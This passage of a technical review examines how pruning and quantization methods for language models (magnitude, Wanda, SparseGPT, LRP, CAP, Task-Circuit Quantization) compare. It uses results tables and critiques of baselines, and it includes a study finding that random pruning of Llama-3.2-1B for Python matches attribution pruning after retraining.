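It is less clear why removing small neurons does more harm than removing random ones. The paper attributes the harm to magnitude pruning removing the largest neurons, which carry information about names and positions. But according to its description of the method, magnitude pruning removes the smallest neurons, so the explanation can't be right as it stands. Random pruning also took the same share of neurons from every layer, whereas magnitude pruning ranked all the model's neurons together and could have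 taken far more from some layers than from others. FLAP's results show how much the allocation across layers can matter. Each random condition also appears to use only one random draw.

### When perplexity ranks the models wrongly

Engineers often judge a pruned model by its perplexity on general text. Faumi and Sumanathilaka measured perplexity on simple stories. The intact model has a perplexity of 11.5 on these stories and an IOI accuracy of 94.8%.

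| Removed parts | Chosen by | Perplexity at 30% | IOI accuracy at 30% | Perplexity at 50% | IOI accuracy at 50% | Perplexity at 70% | IOI accuracy at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | smallest weights | 23.4 | 51.4% | 41.2 | 45.7% | 83.8 | 47.9% |
| Heads | chance | 140.1 | 36.4% | 140.7 | 31.0% | 538.4 | 41.6% |
| Neurons | smallest weights | 74.6 | 17.7% | 262.3 | 33.7% | 18,934 | 42.2% |
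| Neurons | chance | 102.1 | 35.6% | 300.5 | 38.2% | 1,126 | 47.9% |

At 30% sparsity, the model with the inverted circuit has lower perplexity than either randomly pruned model but is about half as accurate on IOI. At 50%, magnitude pruning of neurons again gives lower perplexity than random pruning but worse IOI accuracy. IOI accuracy also improves as magnitude pruning removes more of the small neurons, because heavier damage weakens the misdirected signal and moves the model back towards guessing.

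These rankings compare models that are all badly damaged. A perplexity of 74.6 is more than six times the original, and nobody would deploy such a model without recovery training, which might well repair the circuit. The inversion can also be detected without circuit analysis, since an IOI accuracy of 17.7% in a two-way choice is well below chance, although the paper argues that accuracy can hide this kind of failure. Testing the model on general text does not reveal the failure, nor does checking that the circuit's heads are still there.

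The results also depend on the task. Faumi and Sumanathilaka repeated the experiment on Greater-Than, where the MLPs do most of the computation. Removing the smallest 30% of heads reduced the share of valid end years from 94.0% to 66.1%, while removing the smallest 30% of neurons reduced it to 0.2%. The neurons carry out much of the comparison in Greater-Than, whereas in IOI they matter because the heads read their outputs.

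### Circuit analysis as a check on compressed models

Without using circuits, two studies of larger models also found damage that common tests miss. According to *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026), pruned models often keep their scores when they choose from a fixed list of answers but fail when they generate text. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers from five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Removing eight of Llama-2 7B's 32 attention layers lowered its accuracy on a set of yes/no questions only from 77.7% to 76.5%. Across the models, though, calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) often got worse even where accuracy held steady, and so did the fit between the models' answers and standard explanations of which input words drove them.

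Circuit analysis can help explain why a pruned model fails. At 70% sparsity, removing the smallest heads and removing random neurons both leave GPT-2 Small with an IOI accuracy of 47.9%. Removing the heads deletes the ones that write the answer, while removing neurons leaves those heads intact but weakens the signal they depend on. An engineer might therefore restore a few heads in the first model and retrain the MLPs in the second, although Faumi and Sumanathilaka didn't test any repairs.

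A check on a pruned model has to measure what the surviving parts do. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) studied three models using sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few learned directions, called features. They trained autoencoders on each model before and after pruning and matched up the features. They then switched off the 100 best-preserved and the 100 worst-preserved features, one at a time. Removing features from either group changed the model's output about equally, so how well a feature survived pruning didn't show how much it mattered to the output.

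In Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, 76% of the rarest features survived magnitude pruning at 30% sparsity, compared with 15% of the most common. Borobia and colleagues infer that pruning spares specialised information, but the result may reflect how the autoencoders were trained. Two autoencoders trained on the same unpruned model from different random starting points shared fewer than 4% of their features. The comparisons across pruning levels seem to have used the same starting point. A feature that rarely fires gets less training, so it may match across pruning levels because it has moved less from where it began.

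Circuits are hard to use as a routine check mainly because someone must first find the circuit in the original model, and researchers have done this for only a few narrow tasks. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that the check would be most valuable for safety behaviour, since pruning that inverts a refusal mechanism could be worse than pruning that removes it. They call this an extrapolation, because GPT-2 Small has had no safety training and so has no refusal mechanism to test.

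## Compressing language models with circuit-style importance scores

Faumi and Sumanathilaka analysed circuits after pruning to find out what had gone wrong. Other researchers use interpretability before pruning, to decide which weights to remove. If engineers can choose those weights better with circuit discovery scores than with ordinary pruning scores, they can shrink a model further for the same loss of accuracy. The usual baseline is Wanda, a pruning score that doesn't require gradients or knowledge of what any part of the model does.

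### Magnitude, Wanda and SparseGPT

Magnitude pruning scores a weight by its size, |W|. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced Wanda, which multiplies this by the size of the input that the weight acts on:

score of Wᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

Here ‖Xⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of input j's squared values over all the tokens in some sample texts. (Contrastive-FLAP has the same form, but uses the difference between two prompts instead of the input itself.)

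Magnitude pruning and Wanda can remove different weights. Suppose that over four tokens a neuron's first input is 10, −10, 10 and −10, and its second is 1, −1, 1 and −1. Their weights are 0.5 and 2, so the output is 7 or −7. Magnitude pruning removes the smaller weight, 0.5, and the output shrinks to 2 or −2. Wanda multiplies each weight's magnitude by the L2 norm of its input over the four tokens, which gives 0.5 × 20 = 10 for the first weight and 2 × 2 = 4 for the second. It removes the second, and the output shrinks only to 5 or −5.

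Large models often have inputs this unequal. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work that found that in models with more than about 6 billion parameters, a few activations are around 100 times as large as typical ones, and setting them to zero makes the model's predictions much worse.

SparseGPT, which Frantar and Alistarh published in 2023, also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the ones it removes. In the example the two inputs always rise and fall together, so SparseGPT could delete the second weight and raise the first from 0.5 to 0.7, which restores the output exactly. Its score is

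Wᵢⱼ² / [(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹]ⱼⱼ

where XᵀX records how the inputs vary together and λ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable. This is Hassibi and Stork's method applied to one layer at a time. If the inputs are unrelated and λ is zero, the score reduces to the square of Wanda's, so Wanda makes the same simplification that Le Cun and colleagues made in 1989 when they dropped the interactions between weights.

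The simplification reduces accuracy only slightly. Sun and colleagues removed half of the weights from LLaMA-7B and averaged its accuracy over seven tasks. The full model scored 60.0%, SparseGPT 54.9%, Wanda 54.2% and magnitude pruning 46.9%. On the 65-billion-parameter version, Wanda scored 0.3 points below the full model. They also report that computing Wanda's score can be 300 times faster than computing SparseGPT's. These results are for weights removed without a fixed pattern, and Wanda's accuracy on LLaMA-7B fell to 48.5% with the 2:4 pattern that GPUs can accelerate.

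Wanda works well partly because it ranks each weight only against the others that feed the same output neuron, and removes the same share of weights from every neuron. Sun and colleagues found that this worked better in language models than ranking all of a layer's weights together, even when the score was plain magnitude, but they found no such advantage in image classifiers.

None of the three scores accounts for what happens after the layer. A weight can have a large effect on a neuron that later layers hardly use. Circuit-style scores should do better here because they measure effects on the model's output. But pruning researchers have sought the same information without being interested in circuits. *Wanda++* (2025) describes a method called GBLM that adds gradients to Wanda's score, and proposes its own version that uses gradients from one region of the model at a time.

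### Relevance propagation

Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, replaced Wanda's score with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a technique for explaining a network's predictions. LRP starts from the model's output and works backwards. At each neuron it divides the neuron's relevance among the inputs in proportion to what each contributed:

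relevance of the weight from i to j = (aᵢ·wᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

where aᵢ is the input, zⱼ is the sum of all the contributions to neuron j, and Rⱼ is the relevance that j received from later layers. In the earlier example, the two weights contribute 5 and 2 of an output of 7. If the neuron's relevance is 1.4, they get 1.0 and 0.4. If the neuron has no bearing on the answer, both get nothing, although Wanda would score them as before. LRP belongs to the same family as the first-order score from head pruning, because in practice it multiplies each weight by a modified gradient.

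How the scores can be used depends on the sample text. With general web text, the lowest-scoring weights are candidates for compression. With IOI prompts, the highest-scoring weights form a circuit. With prompts that provoke bad behaviour, the scores identify weights worth deleting.

Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues pruned three models to 50% weight sparsity without recovery training. They computed the importance scores from 128 samples of web text and averaged over three such sets. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text and mean accuracy on seven tasks.

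| Method | TinyLlama | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 7.98 / 48.7% | 5.48 / 59.7% | 6.13 / 63.9% |
| Magnitude | 24.42 / 41.4% | 16.13 / 51.3% | 206.82 / 38.8% |
| Wanda | 11.52 / 45.5% | 6.94 / 55.9% | 9.86 / 57.1% |
| LRP | 11.85 / 44.7% | 7.14 / 54.7% | 9.82 / 55.2% |

LRP easily beats magnitude pruning but does worse than Wanda on everything except Llama-3-8B's perplexity, where the two are within the margin of error. The formulas suggest that LRP does no better because Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues followed Wanda's rule of comparing only weights that feed the same neuron. On any one token, those weights all share the factor Rⱼ/zⱼ, so LRP ranks them by |aᵢ·wᵢⱼ|, as Wanda does. The two rankings can differ only because LRP gives some tokens more influence than others and lets positive and negative scores cancel. The rule therefore discards most of the information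 LRP provides about the rest of the network. They kept it because earlier work had found that ranking weights across a layer or the whole model gave worse results.

LRP improves with more data. With 8,192 samples, it reached a perplexity of 11.35 on TinyLlama, better than the 11.52 Wanda reached with 128 samples. But LRP takes about five seconds per sample on this model, so scoring 8,192 samples takes over 11 hours, while Wanda scores its 128 in about two minutes. LRP also uses about 60 GB of GPU memory for a single sample, compared with 5 GB for Wanda.

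LRP did better at finding circuits. On IOI in OPT-125M, a small Meta model, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues ranked weights across layers instead of neuron by neuron. LRP then removed more of the MLP weights than Wanda before the model failed at the task, and both did far better than plain gradients. None of the methods could remove many attention heads without harm. A score can evidently be better at isolating one narrow behaviour without being better at general compression, because general text provides little basis for ranking one part of the model above another.

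To correct unwanted behavior, they scored OPT-125M's neurons on general text and on 93 prompts that had drawn highly toxic replies, then removed neurons that mattered for those prompts but not for general text. Removing 100 neurons, about 0.3% of the MLP neurons, noticeably reduced toxicity without raising perplexity. A similar procedure made the model less repetitive by deleting about 7,000 individual weights. They showed the drop in toxicity on the same prompts they used to choose the neurons, so it may not carry over to new ones. Removing so few neurons also doesn't meaningfully reduce the memory or compute the model needs.

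Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues do not show that their compressed models run faster. They report times only for computing the importance scores, and they acknowledge that current hardware is poorly suited to the scattered zeros in the compressed models.

### Masking one head at a time

Attribution-based pruning for particular tasks goes back at least to *Task-specific Compression for Multi-task Language Models using Attribution-based Pruning* (2022), which scored neurons by gradient-style attribution and removed whole neurons without training. Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, measure the effect of removing a part instead of estimating it. Their method, Causal Attribution Pruning (CAP), sets one attention head's output to zero, runs the model on a few hundred reasoning problems and records how much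 the loss rises:

Δ(h) = average of (loss with head h masked − loss of the intact model)

They split the problems into three or five subsets and take the median across them to limit the influence of a few extreme examples. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads, so the method takes 1,024 passes over the problems, whereas Wanda takes one.

CAP doesn't then delete the least important heads. Sheth and colleagues tried this and found it brittle: once they had removed a few important heads by mistake, accuracy fell sharply. Instead they convert each head's effect into a factor between 1 and 10,

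I(h) = 1 + 9 · (Δ(h) − Δmin) / (Δmax − Δmin)

and score every weight in that head by |W| · I(h). A weight of 0.02 in the most important head scores 0.2, the same as a weight of 0.2 in the least important one. CAP then sets the lowest-scoring weights in the whole model to zero. The resulting sparsity is unstructured, even though the scores come from whole heads.

MLP weights don't belong to any attention head, so CAP gives each one the average factor for the heads in its layer. About four fifths of the weights in Llama-3-8B's layers are in MLPs, so for most of the network, CAP is magnitude pruning with one multiplier per layer and doesn't use the activations that made Wanda better than magnitude pruning.

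Sheth and colleagues compared CAP with Wanda on three benchmarks: GSM8K (grade-school maths problems), StrategyQA (yes/no questions that require several facts) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions). Each cell gives Wanda's result first and CAP's second.

| Model | Weights removed | GSM8K | StrategyQA | ARC-Challenge | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | none | 79.5% | 69.5% | 81.1% | 6.23 |
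| | 10% | 59.5 / 71.5 | 65.0 / 65.5 | 68.7 / 74.2 | 8.37 / 8.44 |
| | 20% | 72.1 / 65.4 | 60.5 / 63.1 | 43.9 / 70.8 | 8.70 / 9.57 |
| | 50% | 1.7 / 0.5 | 51.7 / 6.9 | 8.5 / 30.1 | 55.6 / 428.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | none | 42.9% | 64.3% | 55.2% | 6.20 |
| | 10% | 46.4 / 45.7 | 65.1 / 65.3 | 34.0 / 34.2 | 5.83 / 5.85 |
| | 20% | 43.6 / 44.4 | 63.8 / 64.8 | 34.9 / 33.4 | 5.89 / 5.93 |
| | 50% | 11.5 / 27.3 | 49.5 / 53.0 | 44.7 / 52.6 | 9.82 / 10.5 |

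At 10% and 20% sparsity, CAP wins nine of the twelve comparisons, five of them by a point or less. The headline gain of 61% is a relative improvement on ARC-Challenge with Llama-3 at 20% sparsity, where CAP scored 70.8% and Wanda 43.9%.

Some scores unexpectedly rise as more weights are removed. With Wanda, Llama-3 does better on GSM8K after losing 20% of its weights than after losing 10%. Mistral loses about 21 points on ARC-Challenge when either method removes 10% of its weights, but regains much of that loss at 50%. The marking may partly explain this, because it counts only a final line in a fixed format. A pruned model that reasons correctly but doesn't follow the format gets no credit. Wanda's 8.5% on a multiple-choice test is well below chance, so in that case the model probably often failed to give a usable answer.

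The Wanda baseline also looks weak. At 50% sparsity it has a perplexity of 55.6 here, whereas Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues got 9.86 with Wanda on the base version of the same model. This may be because Sheth and colleagues computed the scores from reasoning problems instead of web text.

The most important missing baseline is magnitude pruning, which Sheth and colleagues acknowledge they didn't run. CAP multiplies the magnitude pruning score by a causal factor, so only that comparison would show what the causal factor adds. CAP's collapse on Llama-3 at 50% sparsity resembles that of plain magnitude pruning in the earlier table, where perplexity rose to 206.82. Sheth and colleagues attribute CAP's collapse to its coarse treatment of MLPs, which is plausible. In exploratory tests on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs, CAP also seemed to do worse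 than Wanda.

They didn't measure speed or memory use.

### How far to trust a measure of reasoning importance

CAP assumes that researchers can measure how much each part of a model matters for reasoning. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) tested this assumption on four models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Two are ordinary instruction-following Qwen models, and two learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. All four write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

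Ranking heads by their effect on the loss over the final answer tokens gives an order that is close to arbitrary. A chain of thought usually states the answer before it ends, so the model only has to copy it. In all four models, the loss on answer tokens was below 0.004, which corresponds to a probability above 99.6%, and masking most heads barely changed it. In the two R1 models, a single head accounted for more than 96% of the total importance.

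Mishra then pruned whole heads, using either the answer tokens or the reasoning tokens to rank them, and removed enough to halve the model's GSM8K accuracy under the reasoning-token ranking. With the same number of heads removed, accuracy under the answer-token ranking was a further 27.6 percentage points lower on the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model and 32.2 points lower on the Qwen model of the same size. The answer-token ranking did worse with all five random samples of calibration problems. The results for the larger models are inconclusive, with differences of 20.5 and −1.1 points and wide margins of error.

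Causal scores also worked better than weight magnitude in these experiments. At the same number of pruned heads, ranking by magnitude left the R1 model with an accuracy of about 1%, so masking heads and measuring the loss on reasoning tokens identified important heads that magnitude missed. But the method compresses the model poorly. Pruning only 40 of the R1 model's 336 heads halved its accuracy, and the query and output matrices of those 40 heads, which Mishra zeroed, hold about 1% of the model's parameters.

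In the smaller R1 model, removing a single MLP neuron typically changed the loss by less than the numerical error. Importance rankings of single neurons computed on two halves of the data had a correlation of 0.06. The correlation rose to 0.37 for groups of 30 neurons and 0.78 for groups of 100. Mishra concludes that importance is reproducible only for groups of about 100 or more neurons.

The proposed explanation is that the effects of single neurons cancel. Removing a group of 100 neurons raised the loss in 45 of 50 cases, but the neurons' individual effects summed to a negative number in all 50. This evidence is less convincing than the correlations, because each individual effect is smaller than the measurement error, and a slight bias in the calculation could push every sum in the same direction.

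Mishra also looked for heads and neurons that matter specifically for reasoning, by subtracting each one's importance on matched text without reasoning from its importance on reasoning text. For heads, the resulting ranking differed from the ordinary importance ranking no more than it changed when Mishra recomputed it on different data. For neurons, removing the 1% with the highest reasoning-specific scores raised the loss by 0.42, while removing the 1% with the highest ordinary scores raised it by 0.70. Removing random groups had almost no effect. The neurons that matter most for reasoning seem to be largely the same ones that matter for other text.

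### Which findings apply to CAP

The problem with answer tokens doesn't apply directly to CAP. Mishra checked the June paper by Sheth and colleagues and found that CAP doesn't score the model's own chain of thought followed by its answer, so the model has nothing to copy from. But a related problem might apply, because Mishra also ranked heads by the loss on the final answer with the chain of thought removed, as a control. The model couldn't copy the answer in that case, yet pruning by this ranking was about as bad as pruning by the copied answers. CAP measures the loss on the target text that comes with each benchmark problem, which resembles this control when the target is only "yes" or a letter.

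The limit of 100 neurons doesn't undermine CAP, because CAP measures heads, which are large enough to have reproducible effects. It multiplies a head's score into single weights but doesn't measure those weights separately. The finding does count against one of Sheth and colleagues' suggested improvements, patching single neurons to fix the treatment of MLPs.

CAP also follows Mishra's advice to use ordinary importance instead of a reasoning-specific contrast. But if the two measures can't be separated, Sheth and colleagues have no evidence that CAP protects reasoning circuits, and it may only protect heads that matter for most text.

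Finally, Mishra found that the results varied widely with the choice of calibration problems. On the 7-billion-parameter models, the difference between the two rankings had a standard deviation of 17 to 21 points across samples. Mishra removed whole heads at the point where accuracy drops steeply, so lighter pruning of scattered weights may well be more stable. Still, Sheth and colleagues used a single random seed for sampling and reported no margins of error, so most of CAP's small wins are hard to interpret.

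### Capability-Guided Compression

While the methods above score components by their effect on the output, *Capability-Guided Compression* (Gupta, 2026) proposes scoring them by how many different things they represent. The method trains a sparse autoencoder on each component and computes a "capability density" from how many features the component uses, how evenly it uses them, and how consistently they appear across different kinds of text. Components with higher density would keep more of their weights. Gupta also sketches proofs that this allows more compression before the model collapses, based on an assumption about how features spread across weights.

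Gupta tested the proposal on the 384 heads of GPT-2 Medium, and the measurements don't support it. A head's density had no significant correlation (−0.08) with the damage from removing it. Removing half of the weights in the heads' output matrices raised perplexity from 26.68 to 27.57 when every head lost the same share, to 27.87 when denser heads kept more, and to 27.86 when denser heads lost more.

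Gupta's stated main finding is that density is almost uncorrelated with Wanda's score and therefore carries new information, but random numbers would also be uncorrelated with Wanda's score. Gupta openly reports the failures and attributes them to the small model, the use of perplexity and the brief training of the autoencoders. Any of these explanations could be right, but nobody has yet shown that the idea works on a larger model.

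### Choosing which weights to keep precise

A circuit-style score has produced a clearer gain in quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Most language models store weights in 16 bits. With 2 bits, each weight can take only four values, so the model needs about an eighth of the memory but loses a lot of accuracy. Some methods therefore keep a small share of the weights at full precision, which requires a way to choose those weights.

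Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Circuit Quantization*, adapted edge attribution patching for this decision. They replaced its activations with weights, and the corrupted prompt with a version of the model whose weights are already rounded:

score of W = |W| · |∂L/∂W| · |Q(W) − W|

where Q(W) is the rounded weight. The last two factors estimate how much rounding this weight would change the loss. Xiao and colleagues added |W| to protect important weights that happen to lie close to a rounded value, although this can't help much, since a product with a factor near zero stays near zero. They keep roughly the top 0.35% of weights at 16 bits.

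They gave the rival methods the same calibration data and at least as much memory. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct with about 2.1 bits per weight, their method scored 36.1% on GSM8K and 49.2% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The best rival, SliM-LLM, scored 20.1% and 34.8%, and the unquantized model scored 73.5% and 66.5%. Their method led SliM-LLM by 21.9 points on turning questions into database queries. It also led by 7.2 points on one part of MMLU when both methods used general text for calibration instead of task examples, so the advantage doesn't depend on matching the data to the task.

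The gain is smaller at about 3 bits, where the models are good enough to be useful. Xiao and colleagues report keeping 96% of the full model's MMLU score, 5.25 points above a method called SPQR. But SliM-LLM was stronger than SPQR at this size, and the lead over SliM-LLM works out at about two points. Someone short of memory might also do better with a newer, smaller model than with a 2-bit one, though the tests behind this comparison differ. In Mishra's tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 74% on GSM8K and needs about 3 GB at 16 bits, while Llama-3-8B needs at least 2.1 GB at 2.1 bits per weight.

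### The five questions

| Method | Circuit tool? | Gain measured? | Beat a matched baseline? | Beyond a toy task? | Adopted or reproduced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP pruning | Yes | Accuracy at equal sparsity, no speed | No, Wanda was slightly better with equal data | Yes | Not shown |
| CAP | Yes, for heads only | Accuracy at equal sparsity, no speed | Mostly, but against a weak baseline and without magnitude pruning | Yes | Not shown |
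| Capability-Guided Compression | No, it scores features instead of effects on behaviour | No | No, it did worse than uniform pruning | No | Not shown |
| Task-Circuit Quantization | Yes, adapted to weights | Yes, accuracy at equal memory | Yes | Yes | Not shown |

Circuit-style scores haven't yet convincingly beaten Wanda at pruning, and nobody has shown that they make a model faster. Better scores alone might not increase speed, since the LRP and CAP models have scattered zeros, whereas people who prune for speed choose which parts to remove by measuring their effect on latency. The LRP and CAP compression results also don't include a comparison with random pruning.

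Task-Circuit Quantization comes closest to a capability gain from a circuit tool, because it achieves higher accuracy on realistic tasks with the same memory. It is harder to say how much credit circuit discovery deserves. Xiao and colleagues say they modeled their method on edge attribution patching, and they borrowed its comparison between a clean and a corrupted version. But edge attribution patching uses the first-order estimate from pruning, and GBLM added gradients to Wanda's score for ordinary pruning in 2023. Quantization researchers could plausibly have arrived at the same score without circuit discovery, though Xiao and colleagues did get it from there.

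## Cutting a general language model down to Python

The tests of LRP and CAP did not include the simplest baseline, removing parts at random. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) included it in *On the creation of narrow AI*, a study of whether engineers can move one skill from a general model into a much smaller one. A coding assistant doesn't need to know Roman history or recipes, so a model with only coding knowledge could be cheaper to run. Michaud and colleagues think it might also be safer, because it may have fewer dangerous capabilities and be easier to understand. Others have also tried to make narrow models, for example in *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models* (2025).

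### Why skills are hard to separate

Cutting a general language model down to Python would be easy if each task had its own neurons. An engineer could run the model on Python code, keep the neurons that matter for it and delete the rest.

A single neuron often responds to many unrelated kinds of input. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network needs to represent more features (properties of the input or of the answer) than it has neurons. It therefore represents each feature as a pattern across several neurons, and the patterns overlap.

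Suppose two neurons represent three features. The network could use the values (1, 0) for feature A, (−0.5, 0.87) for B and (−0.5, −0.87) for C, three directions 120° apart. Deleting the first neuron leaves 0, 0.87 and −0.87, so A disappears. Deleting the second leaves 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the network can no longer tell B from C. Both neurons help represent more than one feature, and deleting either one loses information that the other doesn't carry.

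Features can also be spread out even when there are enough neurons for all of them, because ordinary training doesn't reward a network for keeping tasks separate. Michaud and colleagues cite studies using sparse autoencoders in which most features were spread over many dimensions.

### Two skills in one small network

They first studied the problem on parity, the task of deciding whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even. In their version, each input starts with control bits that show which subtasks are active. Each subtask has a few bits of its own, and when several are active, the network has to give the parity of all their bits together.

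Parity is hard to learn because a network that tracks 15 of 16 relevant bits does no better than chance. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on four 4-bit subtasks and their 16-bit combination, and 27 learned the combination. Of 40 networks trained on the combination alone, none learned it within two billion samples. The subtasks probably help because a network can learn the four small parities first and then combine them. For tasks like this, someone who wants a narrow skill may have to train a broader model and then cut it down. However, Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived, and point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text.

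They then tried pruning networks trained on six 3-bit subtasks and two combinations, one of the first three subtasks and one of the last three. To keep the first combination, they removed the neurons whose ablation changed the loss on it least, then trained the network on that combination for 1,000 more steps. This is too little training to learn the task from scratch, so any recovery must draw on what survived the pruning.

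The two skills were often entangled. Even when Michaud and colleagues pruned as far as they could while still recovering the first combination, a little training often brought back part of the second. Some neurons had high scores for both. The overlap depended heavily on the random initialization, and in some networks pruning for one combination permanently removed the other.

### Separating skills with a group lasso penalty

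Further training can push a skill into fewer neurons. Michaud and colleagues used a group lasso penalty, which treats all the weights going into and out of a neuron as one group:

loss on the wanted task + λ · Σ_g √(sum of the squared weights in group g)

The square root makes the penalty favour a few large neurons over many small ones. Two neurons whose squared weights each sum to 25 add 5 each to the penalty, for a total of 10. If one neuron held all the weight, with squares summing to 50, the total would be only about 7.1. A penalty on the sum of squares would be 50 in both cases. The group lasso also keeps pushing a neuron's weights toward zero equally hard as they shrink, so a neuron that contributes too little to the task ends up at zero.

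After 10,000 steps of this training on the first combination, Michaud and colleagues could remove more neurons without losing that combination. They could no longer recover the second combination at any level of pruning. So the skills could be separated even though they were entangled in the original network, but this took training as well as choosing which neurons to remove.

### Even digits

The next test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The general network had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons and recognised all ten digits with 98.7% accuracy. The narrow task was to classify only the even digits. Michaud and colleagues required 97% accuracy and recorded how many neurons and training examples each method needed to reach it.

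They compared training a small network from scratch, distilling the general network into a small one, pruning with group lasso, and pruning by attribution score followed by recovery training. For a given network size, both pruning methods reached 97% with fewer examples than the other two methods. Distillation and training from scratch also couldn't reach 97% consistently with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, but aggressive pruning could. The best approach was often to cut the network quickly to its final size, despite the initial damage, and then retrain it. Group lasso also worked but was very sensitive to its settings.

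### Llama-3.2-1B on Python

Michaud and colleagues then moved to Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta language model with about 1.2 billion parameters, and measured how well it predicted the next token in Python files from GitHub. They pruned MLP neurons and residual stream dimensions. Removing a residual dimension deletes every weight that reads from it or writes to it, so all the matrices connected to the stream shrink. In most runs, they removed 50–95% of the neurons and 50–90% of the residual dimensions.

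Michaud and colleagues ranked the model's parts with the first-order score from head pruning, computed on Python files. Deleting even a modest share of neurons in this order raised the loss quickly. Group lasso training made the model more tolerant of pruning but slightly worse overall. It was also less efficient than simply pruning the model and then retraining it, so they used that simpler method for the main comparison.

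That comparison plots the size of the final model against the amount of Python data needed to reach a given loss. Pruned models did far better than both Llama-style models trained from scratch and students distilled from the larger Llama-3.1-8B. Michaud and colleagues call this finding tentative, and conclude that someone who already has a general model should prune it instead of distilling it.

However, the pruned models had a large head start because they began with weights that Meta had already trained on an enormous amount of text, while the distilled students began with random weights. The comparison doesn't count that text as data. This is fair to someone who can download Llama-3.2-1B for free, but it doesn't show that pruning transfers a skill better than distillation does. A closer comparison would distil into a student already trained on general text. Michaud and colleagues cite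 work by Turc and colleagues in which this substantially improved distillation.

The gap is also uncertain because Michaud and colleagues used the same learning rate and batch size for from-scratch and distilled models of very different sizes. They expect that all their language models could do better with tuning, which could narrow or widen the gap.

### Random pruning does as well

They also pruned Llama-3.2-1B by removing parts at random, then gave it the same recovery training. The model pruned by attribution started ahead, but the randomly pruned one caught up.

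In one pair of runs, pruning by attribution and pruning at random each removed 50% of the neurons and 20% of the residual dimensions. By Llama's published dimensions, that leaves roughly 0.67 billion of the original 1.24 billion parameters. After 5,365 steps of recovery training, the model pruned by attribution had returned to the original model's Python loss of about 1.3, and the randomly pruned model had a loss of 1.301.

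Knowing which parts of Llama matter for Python can't explain why pruning beat distillation. If Llama's knowledge of Python were concentrated in a set of neurons that attribution could find, attribution pruning would keep that set, while random pruning would delete about half of it. The randomly pruned model should then have stayed behind or needed much more training, but it caught up without much more. Both pruned models inherited trained weights, unlike the distilled students.

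Random pruning is also the matched baseline that the five questions require. Michaud and colleagues used attribution, a circuit tool, on a real model and a realistic task. Their pruned models had lower loss for their size and data than distilled ones. But after recovery training, the attribution scores added almost nothing to this gain. The scores may still be useful when little or no retraining is possible.

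Llama may still have parts that specialise in Python, and the scores may just be poor at finding them. Michaud and colleagues compared the logarithm of each part's score with the logarithm of the measured effect of removing it, and found a correlation of 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for residual dimensions. The ranking of residual dimensions therefore barely predicted which removals would hurt performance, so choosing by it should differ little from choosing at random. The neuron scores were much better, so the comparison with random removal is more informative for neurons.

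Their score also averages the gradient over the Python files before taking the absolute value, so a neuron that helps on some files and hurts on others can score close to zero. Michel and colleagues avoided this problem by taking absolute values first. *PALS* (2026) gives another reason to distrust gradient-based scores, which did worse than random allocations when used to decide how much to prune from each layer.

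### Other evidence on random pruning

The result has some precedent. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Random Pruning* reports that networks pruned at random before training can match dense ones under certain conditions, including a suitable network size. Closer to the Llama case, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Randomness in LLM Pruning*, found that removing whole components at random was a surprisingly strong baseline for language models, especially when few were removed. A method that combined random grouping of neurons with a simple activation score performed about as well as gradient-based methods and ran up to 50 times faster. *DRPruning* (2024) reports that the parts its method removed varied with considerable randomness but perplexity did not differ significantly, and suggests that many of a model's parameters are interchangeable.

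In *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025) tested whether it still matters which weights are pruned once the model is retrained. They pruned models to the 2:4 pattern, then retrained them one layer at a time to reproduce the original model's activations. The table shows average accuracy on seven tasks.

| Model | Magnitude, no retraining | Wanda, no retraining | Magnitude, retrained | Wanda, retrained |
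|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 33.3% | 36.8% | 39.3% | 43.1% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 47.5% | 48.6% | 49.0% | 52.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 41.2% | 59.2% | 61.5% | 61.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 51.1% | 69.3% | 69.0% | 69.9% |

On Qwen-2.5-7B, retraining eliminated an 18-point advantage for Wanda. On the 72-billion-parameter model, it reduced a similar advantage to less than one point. Wagner and colleagues needed only about 1.4 hours on one GPU to retrain LLaMA-3-8B after pruning half of its weights. But retraining didn't close the accuracy gap on the smallest Qwen model, and on LLaMA-2-7B the gap grew. Their results therefore support the random-pruning finding mainly for larger models, whereas Michaud and colleagues worked with a small one. Wagner and colleagues also compare three deliberate ways of choosing weights (magnitude, Wanda and SparseGPT) and don't include random choice in this test.

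### Evidence for task-specific neurons

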